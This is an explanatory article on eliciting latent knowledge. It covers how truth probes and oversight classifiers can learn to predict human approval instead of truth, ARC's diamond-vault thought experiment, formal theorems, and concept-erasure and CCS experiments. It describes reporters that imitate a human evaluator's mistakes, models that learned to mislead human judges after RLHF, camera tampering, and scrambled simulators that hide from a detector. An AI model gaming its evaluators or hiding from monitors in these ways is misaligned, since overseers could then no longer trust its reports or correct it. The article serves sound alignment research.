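# Erasing what humans would believe from the signals used to oversee AI

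## How a truth classifier comes to predict human approval

Developers use oversight signals, meaning scores, labels and rewards, to judge an AI system's outputs or train it to produce better ones. Most of these signals begin with people deciding whether an answer, a plan or a program is true or good. A classifier then learns to reproduce such decisions at a scale that no group of people could manage. It can do this very well by relying on what people would believe or approve, which is called the human-approval shortcut. In most training data, predicting what people would believe or approve is almost the same as predicting what is true, so developers cannot tell from good scores which of the two the classifier has learned.

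A neural network that predicts people well probably carries information about their beliefs in its internal numbers. One proposed remedy is to erase that information before training the classifier. If this worked, the classifier would have to use something else, with luck the state of the world. The remedy matters only if the shortcut is a real danger that ordinary training does not already prevent.

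### A probe that judges code

Suppose a company uses a language model to write programs and wants a classifier that judges whether each program is correct. An engineer reads a few thousand programs and labels them. The developers then run the model on each program and record its representation: the list of numbers that the network computes at some layer for a given input. (Other names for this are activations, embedding and hidden state.)

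The classifier can be a probe, a very small and simple model that takes such a list as its input. A probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total counts as "correct". The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe learns.

Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a correct program, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.0.

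Probes can predict fairly well whether code is correct. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to a small open model whose representation has 2,560 numbers. A linear probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests with an AUROC of 0.881, using only the model's representation of the task before it had written any code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) probed two larger models as they judged finished programs. The probes scored 0.878 and 0.859 on the programming language they were trained on, and 0.790 and 0.693 on a different one.

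It is less clear what these probes detect. One candidate is prompt length, which by itself predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657 in Di Cicco's data. But when Di Cicco subtracted from each of the 2,560 numbers the part that prompt length linearly predicts, the probe still reached 0.842, so length explains only a little. Campos and colleagues found another explanation that is harder to rule out. For one of their models, a probe given only the problem ranked the finished programs as well as a probe that was also given the programs (0.891 against 0.886). Since the first probe had no access to the programs, it must have been detecting the kind of problem that the model tends to get right. When the researchers compared only programs written for the same problem, in a language new to the probe, every method they tried fell to between 0.58 and 0.64.

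A classifier may also learn incidental differences between the correct and incorrect programs in its training set. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) suggests this as a possible reason why such classifiers are sensitive to changes in the data.

### Why correct labels do not settle the matter

All the labels in those experiments came from running tests, so human opinion didn't affect them. When an engineer provides the labels, the probe can also learn to predict what the engineer would say, which fits the labels better than any other property.

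If the engineer labels only programs simple enough for her to be certain about, every label is right. Two rules then fit the data perfectly, "this program is correct" and "the engineer would say this program is correct", and more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them. The rules give different answers only when a program has a bug too subtle for her to notice, and those are the programs the company wanted a classifier for. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce its formal results.

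In practice, there is a sizeable gap between what is correct and what looks correct to people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten computer science and electronics students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They could run the code and write their own test cases, but they still misjudged 31.3% of the programs a model wrote before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to raise a reward modelled on human ratings. They misjudged 45.7% of the programs it wrote afterwards. The increase is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because critics found that the training code had cut off about a third of the programming prompts and capped the model's outputs at 384 tokens (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). However, the critics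 did not rerun the human study, and the 31.3% comes from programs the model wrote before the disputed training.

There is also direct evidence that correct labels can produce a readout of somebody's opinion, in this case the model's own. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four open models answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, recorded whether each answer was correct, and then asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed the answer. The model's judgement usually matches the answer's actual correctness, but Lu was interested in the conflicts, where the model rejects a correct answer or endorses a wrong one.

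Lu subtracted the average representation of incorrect answers from that of correct ones, and scored answers in the other subject along the resulting direction. Lu did not use the model's judgements of its own answers to fit this direction. Yet in all eight comparisons (four models, transferred both ways between the subjects), the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model judged correct above correct answers that it judged wrong. Lu kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only confident self-judgements, so the result does not show how common such conflicts are. It does show that a readout can follow a variable that is absent from its labels, even when the two conflict, if they usually agree.

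### The diamond in the vault

The standard statement of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that predates all of this work. The report describes the SmartVault, a hypothetical building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its controls are too complicated for people, so an AI operates them. The AI has a predictor, which takes a camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions that lead to the best-looking future.

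This works for simple actions. But the search also covers plans that nobody can understand, and some of those end with a thief replacing the diamond with a fake, or with a camera that shows a diamond regardless of what is in the room. The video looks perfect, but the predictor could only predict it correctly by taking the tampering into account, so information about the tampering must be somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting that information out.

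An obvious approach is to attach a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter on episodes in which a weak AI runs the vault and they understand everything that happens, then hope it also answers honestly in episodes they don't fully understand.

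Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. For concreteness, they assume that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by rules of probability.

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has inferred and converts it into human terms. If the predictor has one variable for each point in space, recording what is there, the translator finds the diamond by going through the points.
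- The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has inferred. It takes the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

If a thief has tampered with the camera and taken the diamond, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. In the code example, the language model is the predictor, the probe is the reporter, and the engineer is the person whose conclusions a simulator would reproduce.

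The two reporters give the same answers in the training episodes, so they have the same loss. But if the people who label the episodes make even one mistake that the simulator can reproduce, the simulator has a lower loss than the translator, because its answer matches the mistaken label.

Cleverer training data helps only partly. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who are watching, and then label the episode with what really happened. A reporter that simulates those colleagues would get some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates an observer thorough enough to check for every trick a human could invent would still answer correctly. It would fail later, on a trick that relies on physics no human understands. In that case, the reporter's concepts may not match ours. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map an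 AI's model of the world onto a human's.

ARC looks for worst cases, so any coherent scenario in which a strategy fails counts against it, however unlikely. ARC's argument therefore establishes that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect that also include an agent's decision and its reward. In the code example, let Y be whether the program is correct, D the classifier's answer, and E the evaluator's best guess about Y given what the evaluator can see. The reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The truth affects the reward only through the evaluator.

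An answer D about a variable Y is truthful if D = Y, and honest if D is the most probable value of Y according to the agent's own model of the world. Friedl and colleagues show that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, so rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones. But developers can only reward answers that the evaluator believes are true.

The first theorem concerns an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. Write x for everything the agent observes. Mistakes are learnable if, for some question and some training distribution, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable truth:

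argmax_y P(E = y | x) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | x)

Suppose the engineer never checks for integer overflow, and a program contains one. Given the code, the probability that the program is correct might be 0.05, while the probability that she calls it correct might be 0.9. The classifier then earns the most reward by answering "correct". If she instead mislabels one program in ten at random, and nothing in the code predicts which, her most probable label for a clear case is still the true one, so the classifier can't earn more reward by giving a false answer.

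Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, their general term for the human simulator. A robustly capable agent is one that gives the best-rewarded answers under every distribution in question. In their proof, the best-rewarded answer is the one the evaluator is most likely to give. On some inputs the agent's own model does not support that answer, but an optimal agent gives it anyway.

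This condition looks easy to meet. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. A crude rule that a machine can apply in moments, whether the program passes the benchmark's two simplest tests, predicted their verdicts better than actual correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 versus 0.49). Two evaluators agreed with each other at 0.63.

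The second theorem assumes that the evaluator is perfect on every training distribution but errs on some distribution outside them. Matching the truth and matching the evaluator then have the same optimal answers throughout training but different ones later. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the simulator. This conclusion is much weaker than the first theorem's. It means an honest agent isn't guaranteed, but it gives no probability of getting the simulator, and training could still nearly always yield an honest agent.

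### What the theorems assume

Both results assume that the agent and the world it reports on share one set of variables, and that questions refer to those variables without ambiguity. The theorems therefore leave out the mismatch of concepts at the centre of ARC's report, which may be the hardest part of the problem. The assumption makes honest reporting easier, so dropping it would not avoid a negative result. The first theorem also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except its reward. This condition suits a classifier that sorts programs, but it suits less well a classifier whose scores train another system, since that system may then change what it writes.

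The second theorem relies mostly on indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Real training, however, tends to produce some agents rather than others. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, give reasons for hope. Neural networks tend to fit simpler functions first, and strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels correct some of the errors in them, so the truth may be easier to learn. But the strong models also copy some of the errors, and Harris and colleagues argue that systematic ones are the most likely to persist, because training favors a simple wrong rule that explains many labels.

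Christiano and colleagues had examined the same hope, that a penalty on complexity should favour the translator because a simulator needs a whole model of a human and a translator needs only something like a dictionary. They objected that the simulator's size depends only on the human, while the dictionary grows as the machine's concepts move further from ours, so past some point the translator is more complex. Which is simpler for a given model is an empirical question.

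Two classifiers can give identical answers throughout training but compute them differently. Methods that use a model's internals let a developer inspect or alter that computation, which may give the developer grounds to prefer one classifier. Such a strategy is not indifferent, so the second theorem does not cover it. Training an ordinary probe does not qualify, because although the probe takes internal numbers as its input, training still selects only for its answers on the labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues likewise thought that information beyond a reporter's behaviour was probably necessary.

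The theorem doesn't cover these methods, but that isn't evidence that they work. Friedl and colleagues prove nothing about them and leave the use of interpretability for feedback to future work. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues tried were also based on more than behaviour, such as a reporter's complexity or running time. For each penalty they found a scenario in which it failed, although they thought the one on running time was more promising.

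Erasure also bears on the first theorem, because a learnable mistake is defined in terms of x, the agent's observations. Suppose developers could remove from the representation everything that predicts where the engineer goes wrong. Her mistakes would then be random given the probe's input. Even if she erred only by accepting a fixed share of faulty programs, the probe's scores would be too high but would still rank the programs correctly. But the information to remove overlaps with the information to keep. An integer overflow, for example, predicts that the engineer will misjudge a program and is also the reason the program fails.

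## The argument for erasing human belief, premise by premise

In early 2022, ARC ran a contest for new strategies for eliciting latent knowledge. An entry could win a prize if it survived every counterexample ARC had already described, even if a new one would break it. ARC said in its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that it was most interested in entries that made the training loss depend on the model's structure as well as its answers.

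One entrant, Calvin McCarter, proposed making the reporter blind to the human mind. The "mind-blindness" strategy has three parts:

- A human simulator, which developers build deliberately, learns to predict how a person would explain their answer to a question about the vault.
- A detector learns to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's activations.
- The reporter learns to answer questions correctly and, at the same time, to make the detector fail.

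The detector works on activations because a test of the reporter's outputs would be too easy to pass. A reporter can contain a good model of people and still give bad predictions of what they would say. McCarter argued that it would be much harder for a reporter to simulate a person without leaving a trace in its activations.

This is a form of concept erasure, which means editing representations so that nothing can predict a chosen concept from them. This version and every later one also penalize honest reporters, unless the detector looks for something about people other than their correct beliefs. When the vault is working normally, the diamond is safe and a person would believe that it is. An honest reporter has to represent the fact that the diamond is safe, and the detector can use that fact to predict part of the simulator's state.

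### What the contest organizers answered

The contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. McCarter's entry was one of 24 that received an honourable mention, worth $1,000. The organizers grouped it with other proposals to train a reporter that is useless for working out what a human will believe. Some of these involved measuring how much a reporter must change before it predicts people well, or looking for structural similarities between the reporter and a known model of people.

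The organizers pointed out that all these proposals need a definition of "predicting human behaviour" that differs from "answering questions well". They suggested that a developer could either use questions that people are uncertain about and that the training data leave out, or ask for people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

The counterexample was a scrambled human simulator. Any program has a more complicated version that does the same job but is very hard to adapt to a different job. Cryptographers call the extreme form of this indistinguishability obfuscation. A scrambled simulator would still give the answers a person would give, but a detector could get nothing useful from its activations. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating the predictor's knowledge, even the scrambled version may take less computation than the honest reporter, and training could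 select it.

Like ARC's other counterexamples, this one is only a possibility. But it is more worrying for McCarter's strategy than for some other strategies, because the reporter is trained against the detector. Any change that hides the simulation from the detector improves the reporter's loss, even if the simulation remains. Developers could instead edit the representations of a finished network, which was never trained against a detector and so was not rewarded for hiding anything from one.

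Another contestant proposed a similar idea and found a counterexample to it. The proposal added an output that deliberately simulated people, then penalized the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation to that output or reading similar parts of the predictor. The counterexample was a reporter that avoids the penalty by wasting some computation and reading a few extra parts at random.

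The proposals closest to erasure won prizes. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant listed as "P", suggested compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state would have to contain enough information to answer many questions, but too little to reconstruct the camera footage. Without the footage, a reporter could not easily predict in detail what a person watching it would believe.

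The Alignment Research Center replied that the compressor could itself simulate the person. If the only question is whether the diamond is safe, the compressor could work out what a person would say and pass on only that answer. This summary is extremely short and nobody could reconstruct a video from it, yet it reproduces any mistake the person would make. With many questions, the same method takes much more computation, since the simplest version has to go through every possible world. The Center wasn't sure that this was computationally feasible, and it thought that compression did make a bad reporter's job harder. In practice, it expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

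A commenter on ARC's announcement suggested withholding information from the reporter instead. People would label each episode using a high-resolution camera, while the reporter would get only a low-resolution feed. A reporter that works out what a person would conclude from the low-resolution feed would then do worse than one that gives the predictor's honest probability. Another commenter replied that a good predictor could also estimate what people would think with more information. Since people with the high-resolution camera label the training episodes correctly, a reporter that gives this estimate does as well as the honest one. The plan therefore rules out a reporter that simulates badly informed people, but not one that simulates well-informed people, who can still be wrong about harder cases.

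### From belief to appearance

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested the idea of erasure experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, a study of how to catch cases in which several measurements indicate a good outcome that did not occur. One of their methods, probing after concept erasure (PACE), removes the direction that predicts whether all the measurements look good, then trains a probe on trusted data. They credit Jacob Steinhardt with the intuitions that led to PACE.

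The reasoning behind PACE distinguishes real positives, which look good and are good, from fake positives, which look good but are not. Both kinds look equally good, so a classifier that tells them apart cannot be relying on how they look. On this reasoning, developers should remove information about how cases look before they train the classifier.

PACE erases instrument readings, while McCarter wanted to hide what people believe. The two are similar when a person does the measuring. If an engineer judges programs, her verdict is the measurement, and a program that fools her is a fake positive. Using verdicts instead of beliefs also makes labeling practical. Developers have a verdict for every program she has read, including the ones she misjudged, so they can label "looks good to the engineer" without knowing which programs are correct.

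### Five premises and a sixth

The case for erasure needs all of the following to be true:

1. The model represents what people would believe separately from what is true.
2. Developers can locate the representation of belief, or label examples well enough to find it.
3. An edit can remove it.
4. The representation of truth survives the edit.
5. The information about belief does not return when developers train the classifier.

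The intended conclusion is that the classifier then uses the truth. This doesn't follow yet, because the classifier might use something else. The argument requires a sixth premise, that no other shortcut fits the labels as well as the truth does.

The contest assumed the hardest form of the separation between belief and truth. One of ARC's standing counterexamples was a model that can predict a person's mistaken belief before it has worked out the right answer. Such a model must represent the belief and the answer separately, at least for a while. But a model that has only encountered situations in which people are right would predict their beliefs just as well using a single variable for both, which would leave no separate belief to erase.

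Finding the model's representation of the engineer's belief is harder than collecting labels for that belief. If she is right about every program developers use in the search, her verdicts are also perfect labels for correctness, and the search will pick up correctness along with her belief. The examples must therefore include some of her mistakes, although nobody has to know which ones they are.

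Even if developers removed every trace of what a person would conclude, a powerful enough classifier could work out that conclusion again from the footage, if the footage is still available. A linear probe has little capacity to do this, while a classifier with many layers has much more. Removing the footage too, as the prize-winning compression proposals would, makes the belief harder to reconstruct, but also makes it more likely that information about what actually happened is lost.

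### A two-number example

The arithmetic below uses invented numbers to show how an edit might remove appearance and keep the truth.

Suppose that a representation consists of two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is +1 if a program is correct and −1 if it isn't. The second, b, is +1 if the program looks good to the engineer and −1 if it looks bad. Developers have a trusted set of programs, for which they know that a and b match, and an untrusted set, for which a and b may differ. In the untrusted set, 20% of the programs that look good are incorrect, and all the programs that look bad are incorrect.

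Without any edit, the trusted set doesn't determine which rule the probe should learn, because "use a", "use b" and any mixture of the two with positive weights all fit it perfectly. A probe trained by gradient descent from zero weights moves along the difference between the two trusted groups, so it weights a and b equally. It gives real positives a score of 2, bad-looking programs −2, and fakes 0, which is on the boundary.

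This partly succeeds, but it depends on appearance being no more prominent than the truth. If b were ten times as large (+10 or −10), the same training would give real positives a score of 101 and fakes 99, so a little noise would be enough to mix them up.

Now the developers erase appearance. They take the average of the good-looking untrusted programs and subtract the average of the bad-looking ones:

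- The good-looking average is (0.6, 1), because a is +1 in 80% of these programs and −1 in 20%.
- The bad-looking average is (−1, −1).
- The difference is (1.6, 2), which points in the direction (0.8, 1).

They then project this direction out by subtracting from each representation the part that lies along it. The remainder varies only at right angles to (0.8, 1), so a single number proportional to a − 0.8b describes it.

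| Case | a | b | a − 0.8b | With a fake share f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | +1 | +1 | 0.2 | f |
| Looks bad and is bad | −1 | −1 | −0.2 | −f |
| Fake positive | −1 | +1 | −1.8 | −(2 − f) |

The good-looking programs now average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.8 = −0.2, the same as the bad-looking ones, so the remaining number no longer distinguishes the two groups on average. But the trusted set still contains real positives at 0.2 and bad programs at −0.2, so a probe trained on it learns that higher is better. On the untrusted set, the probe scores the fakes far below everything else. The result is the same, up to scale, if b is ten times as large.

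Simply deleting b and keeping a would work perfectly in the example, but only because the example labels its coordinates. In a real network, developers have to estimate which direction represents appearance. Roger and colleagues tried removing the direction used by a linear classifier of appearance, and it didn't work.

The remaining number measures how much better a program is than its appearance suggests, so fakes score much lower than equally bad programs that look bad. If the engineer also rejected some correct programs, those would score highest. The number is fine for sorting good-looking programs into real and fake, but it is a poor general ranking of programs by quality.

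### Why the edit needs fakes

The edit works because of the fakes. Let f be their share among good-looking untrusted programs. The good-looking average is then (1 − 2f, 1), the direction to remove is (1 − f, 1), and the remaining number is proportional to a − (1 − f)b. Real positives score f and bad-looking programs score −f, so the gap between the two trusted groups is 2f.

If there are no fakes, the gap is zero and the edit removes the direction (1, 1). Every program whose appearance matches the truth then ends up at the same point, so training the probe on the trusted labels no longer favors high scores over low ones. For training purposes, the edit has erased the truth along with its appearance, although a fake would still stand out, at −2.

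When the engineer is rarely wrong, there are few fakes, and the gap left after erasure is so small that it can easily be lost in noise. Suppose a and b each carry independent noise of the same size. Before the edit, a probe that adds them separates the trusted groups by 4. With 20% fakes, the gap after the edit is 0.4, which makes the signal about nine times weaker relative to the noise. With 2% fakes, it is about a hundred times weaker.

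Correct programs that look bad help in the same way. If they make up a share g of the bad-looking programs, the gap becomes 2(f + g), because any disagreement between appearance and truth helps to separate the two directions.

Real representations have thousands of numbers, and truth and appearance may not lie along straight lines, so nobody should expect the formula to predict a score, but it does fit one pattern in the experiments. On a dataset of programs that guard or steal a simulated diamond, Roger and colleagues found that PACE outperformed their other leading probes once fakes were common relative to real positives. Developers wouldn't normally know that ratio in advance. In the four training sets that Roger and colleagues built, fakes made up about 9% to 45% of the untrusted cases that looked good.

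### When another shortcut remains

Suppose the representation has a third number, c, that copies b. It might record whether the program passes a few simple tests, which the engineer relies on for her verdict. If the developers include c when they compute the averages, the direction to remove becomes (0.8, 1, 1), and the fakes again get the lowest scores.

The trouble starts if c lies outside the part of the network that they edit, for instance in another layer that the classifier also reads. The classifier then receives two inputs, a − 0.8b and c. On the trusted set, the first differs by only 0.4 between good and bad programs, while c differs by 2. Gradient descent from zero gives them weights in the proportion 0.2 to 1, which leads to these scores:

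- real positives: 0.2 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.04
- programs that look bad and are bad: −1.04
- fake positives: 0.2 × (−1.8) + 1 = 0.64

A classifier that accepts everything above zero now accepts the fakes. Its decisions depend on appearance even though the edit worked exactly as intended on the numbers it covered.

A shortcut can also survive inside the edited part if it fits only the trusted labels. Imagine that one careful programmer wrote all the correct programs in the trusted set, and the model represents this programmer's style. In the untrusted set, style is unrelated to how good a program looks. The two averages therefore don't differ in style, so the edit doesn't remove it, and the probe can use it to fit every trusted label.

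The diamond in the vault offers many such candidates. A commenter on ARC's announcement listed eight statements that are either all true or all false in ordinary training data. The first two are that the diamond was safe a moment ago and that it is safe now. The next four are that light bounces off it, travels towards the camera, arrives there and triggers the electronics. The last two are that a person interprets the signal correctly and believes that the diamond is safe. Developers care only about the second statement, but a reporter could get a low loss by predicting any of them.

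If the untrusted data include thefts in which somebody hacks the camera, the statements about the camera and later steps still indicate a safe diamond, while the earlier statements don't. Erasing appearance can then steer the classifier towards the earlier statements, but the data don't show which of them is the right one. A classifier that tracks the light travelling to the camera would catch every hacked camera but miss a thief who leaves a good replica on the pedestal.

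The commenter proposed a different remedy, a reporter that answers "safe" only if all eight statements hold. This reporter would be harder to fool, but it would also raise the alarm when somebody had only turned off the lights.

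## Can "people believe it" be told apart from "it is true" inside a model?

The first premise of the argument for erasure is that a model represents what people would believe separately from what is true. The second is that developers can find that representation in order to erase it. Much of the evidence on both premises comes from researchers who looked for a model's representation of the truth and found a representation of somebody's opinion instead.

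### The hope that few features resemble truth

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and three colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding truth in a network's activations without any labels. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe reads the model's representation of each text and gives a probability that the answer is true. Call these p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimize this loss:

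(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for an answer and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model are this consistent. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations.) But human belief is an obvious candidate for another such feature, because someone who believes that cats are mammals also rejects the claim that they aren't. Burns discussed this problem separately in December 2022.

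Burns expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. On almost any text, it may help a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it. Representing whether Bill Gates would believe it rarely helps, unless the prompt asks about him. Developers could therefore list the candidates by finding one consistent feature, then a second uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Burns guessed that choosing the right one would then take one to three bits, and thought that even ten bits, enough to pick from 1,024 candidates, would probably be manageable.

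Burns suggested telling the two features apart with questions that only a superhuman model can answer. On these, the human-belief feature should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should give one near 0% or 100%. This works only if people know that they don't know the answer. An engineer who has missed an integer overflow is sure the program is correct, so both features would give extreme probabilities and the test wouldn't separate them. Developers would have to identify the human-belief feature on questions that leave people unsure, then hope it still tracks human belief on questions where people are confidently wrong.

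If the whole plan worked, developers could read the truth feature directly and would not need erasure. Erasure only requires them to identify the human feature.

Burns also guessed that language models at the time might have just one truth-like feature, roughly "what a human would say is true", and that a separate feature for the model's own belief would appear only in models that know more than people. If so, experiments on small models can't show whether the first premise holds for stronger ones. A commenter thought the number of features mattered less than how simply the model represents truth. If truth is a single direction, a probe can find that direction more easily than it can learn to calculate which answers look true.

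### Arbitrary features pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the consistency test doesn't single out truth. A probe can pass the test by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, the two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero.

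Their second theorem shows that any probe can be altered to produce any desired classification while its loss (in a slightly corrected version of the formula) stays exactly the same. The alteration replaces both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever its classification differs from the desired one.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on several models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The basic task was to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, CCS and two standard clustering methods classified the reviews no better than chance. The clustering methods and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead.

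The next experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and after each review it stated, at random, that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to classify the reviews. This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in Alice's opinion.

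In a third experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic. In the worked examples, she always gave the wrong answer when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The final question didn't include her opinion, so simple word matching can't explain the results. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the answer Alice would have given on texts about companies but did well on other topics. The clustering methods mostly gave the correct answer.

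Farquhar and colleagues also rejected the idea that models have few truth-like features. They argued that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Their experiments don't settle this, because every prompt that produced Alice's opinion had introduced Alice, and Burns had allowed for features elicited by a prompt.

The results are more encouraging for erasure than for CCS. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinions, the representations grouped by her opinion, and within each group they separated by what the review said. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments. The representations contained both pieces of information, but nothing in the unsupervised methods specified which one the researchers wanted.

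More recent methods have the same weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. They also tried adding punctuation or changing the tense. The character's agreement was the most prominent of the three features, and it interfered with both methods that used no labels and probes trained on easier, labeled questions. They then tested a hope close to Burns's, that one of several unsupervised predictors would track the truth, but combining predictors helped only partly.

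### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In those experiments, the opinion came from the prompt. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) instead trained models to give wrong answers themselves, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when it contains Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

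The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that has learned "what the model will answer" would follow Bob's errors, while one that has learned "what is correct" would continue to give the right answer. To measure this, they compared each probe with a floor and a ceiling:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method recovered 89% of the gap between probes trained on Bob's wrong labels (the floor) and probes trained and tested on correct labels in Alice's prompts (the ceiling).

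In the hardest test, probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method was logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, applied to the same kind of paired texts that CCS uses. It reached 0.79, or 75% of the gap. CCS itself recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions without labels, as its inventors intended.

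Probes trained to predict Bob's answers also didn't just follow the model's output when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts. This suggests the models represented the correct answer and Bob's answer at the same time, as the first premise requires. But while probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, those on later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output.

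Bob's errors are easier to separate from the truth than most human errors would be. Each error follows one simple rule, which the researchers added by light fine-tuning after the model had learned much about the world, but a model learns human misconceptions from the same text as the facts. Even in this experiment, the best method's share of the gap fell from 76% to 69% when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights (they left out the largest model to save money).

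### Beliefs stated in a story

A more direct way to look for representations of belief is to give a model a story in which a character is mistaken. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes trained on a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these probes could separately decode what the character believes and what a reader who knows everything would believe. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many attention heads in a model that processes video also carry a character's belief, so editing one head would leave the information available in the others.

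The survey also reports that the representation of the all-knowing reader's view stays fairly stable when the wording changes, while the representation of the character's belief is sensitive even to changes that shouldn't matter. An erasure edit that developers fit on one way of describing a belief may therefore miss the same belief in other words.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked at how the separation works. Their models read that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, then completed a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup. By copying small parts of the activations from one prompt to another, the researchers found two components:

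- The value slot holds a color. When they trained an edit to change the model's answer about Anna's belief, it also changed the answer about reality, with 87% to 95% of its original effect in the three main models.
- The router, at the end of the question, selects whether the model reports the belief or the fact. The belief and reality routers are separate and nearly at right angles.

In one model, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero. Removing the reality router lowered accuracy on questions about the cup from 100% to 2%. Removing a mismatched router or random directions had almost no effect.

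Whether belief has its own representation depends on where in the model developers look. If they erased the slot, they would remove the fact along with the belief. If they erased the belief router, the model could no longer report Anna's belief properly, but another component could still read her belief from the text. A third possible target is the information at the word for the color, where a linear probe could tell perfectly whether the color belonged to a belief or a fact. This information wasn't part of the slot that controlled the answer.

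These stories state both the belief and the fact. With a program, the model has to infer both that the code contains a bug and that the engineer will miss it.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used claims that some people believed. For each of 15 historical characters, the researchers collected false statements that the person would have accepted (for Darwin, that an invisible aether carries light waves) and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, a direction that separates the two groups can't simply represent truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, this direction had a cosine of −0.003 with a truth probe's direction, about what two unrelated directions would give. The researchers also fine-tuned the model to play these characters. It then asserted their false beliefs, but the truth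 probe's score for those beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones.

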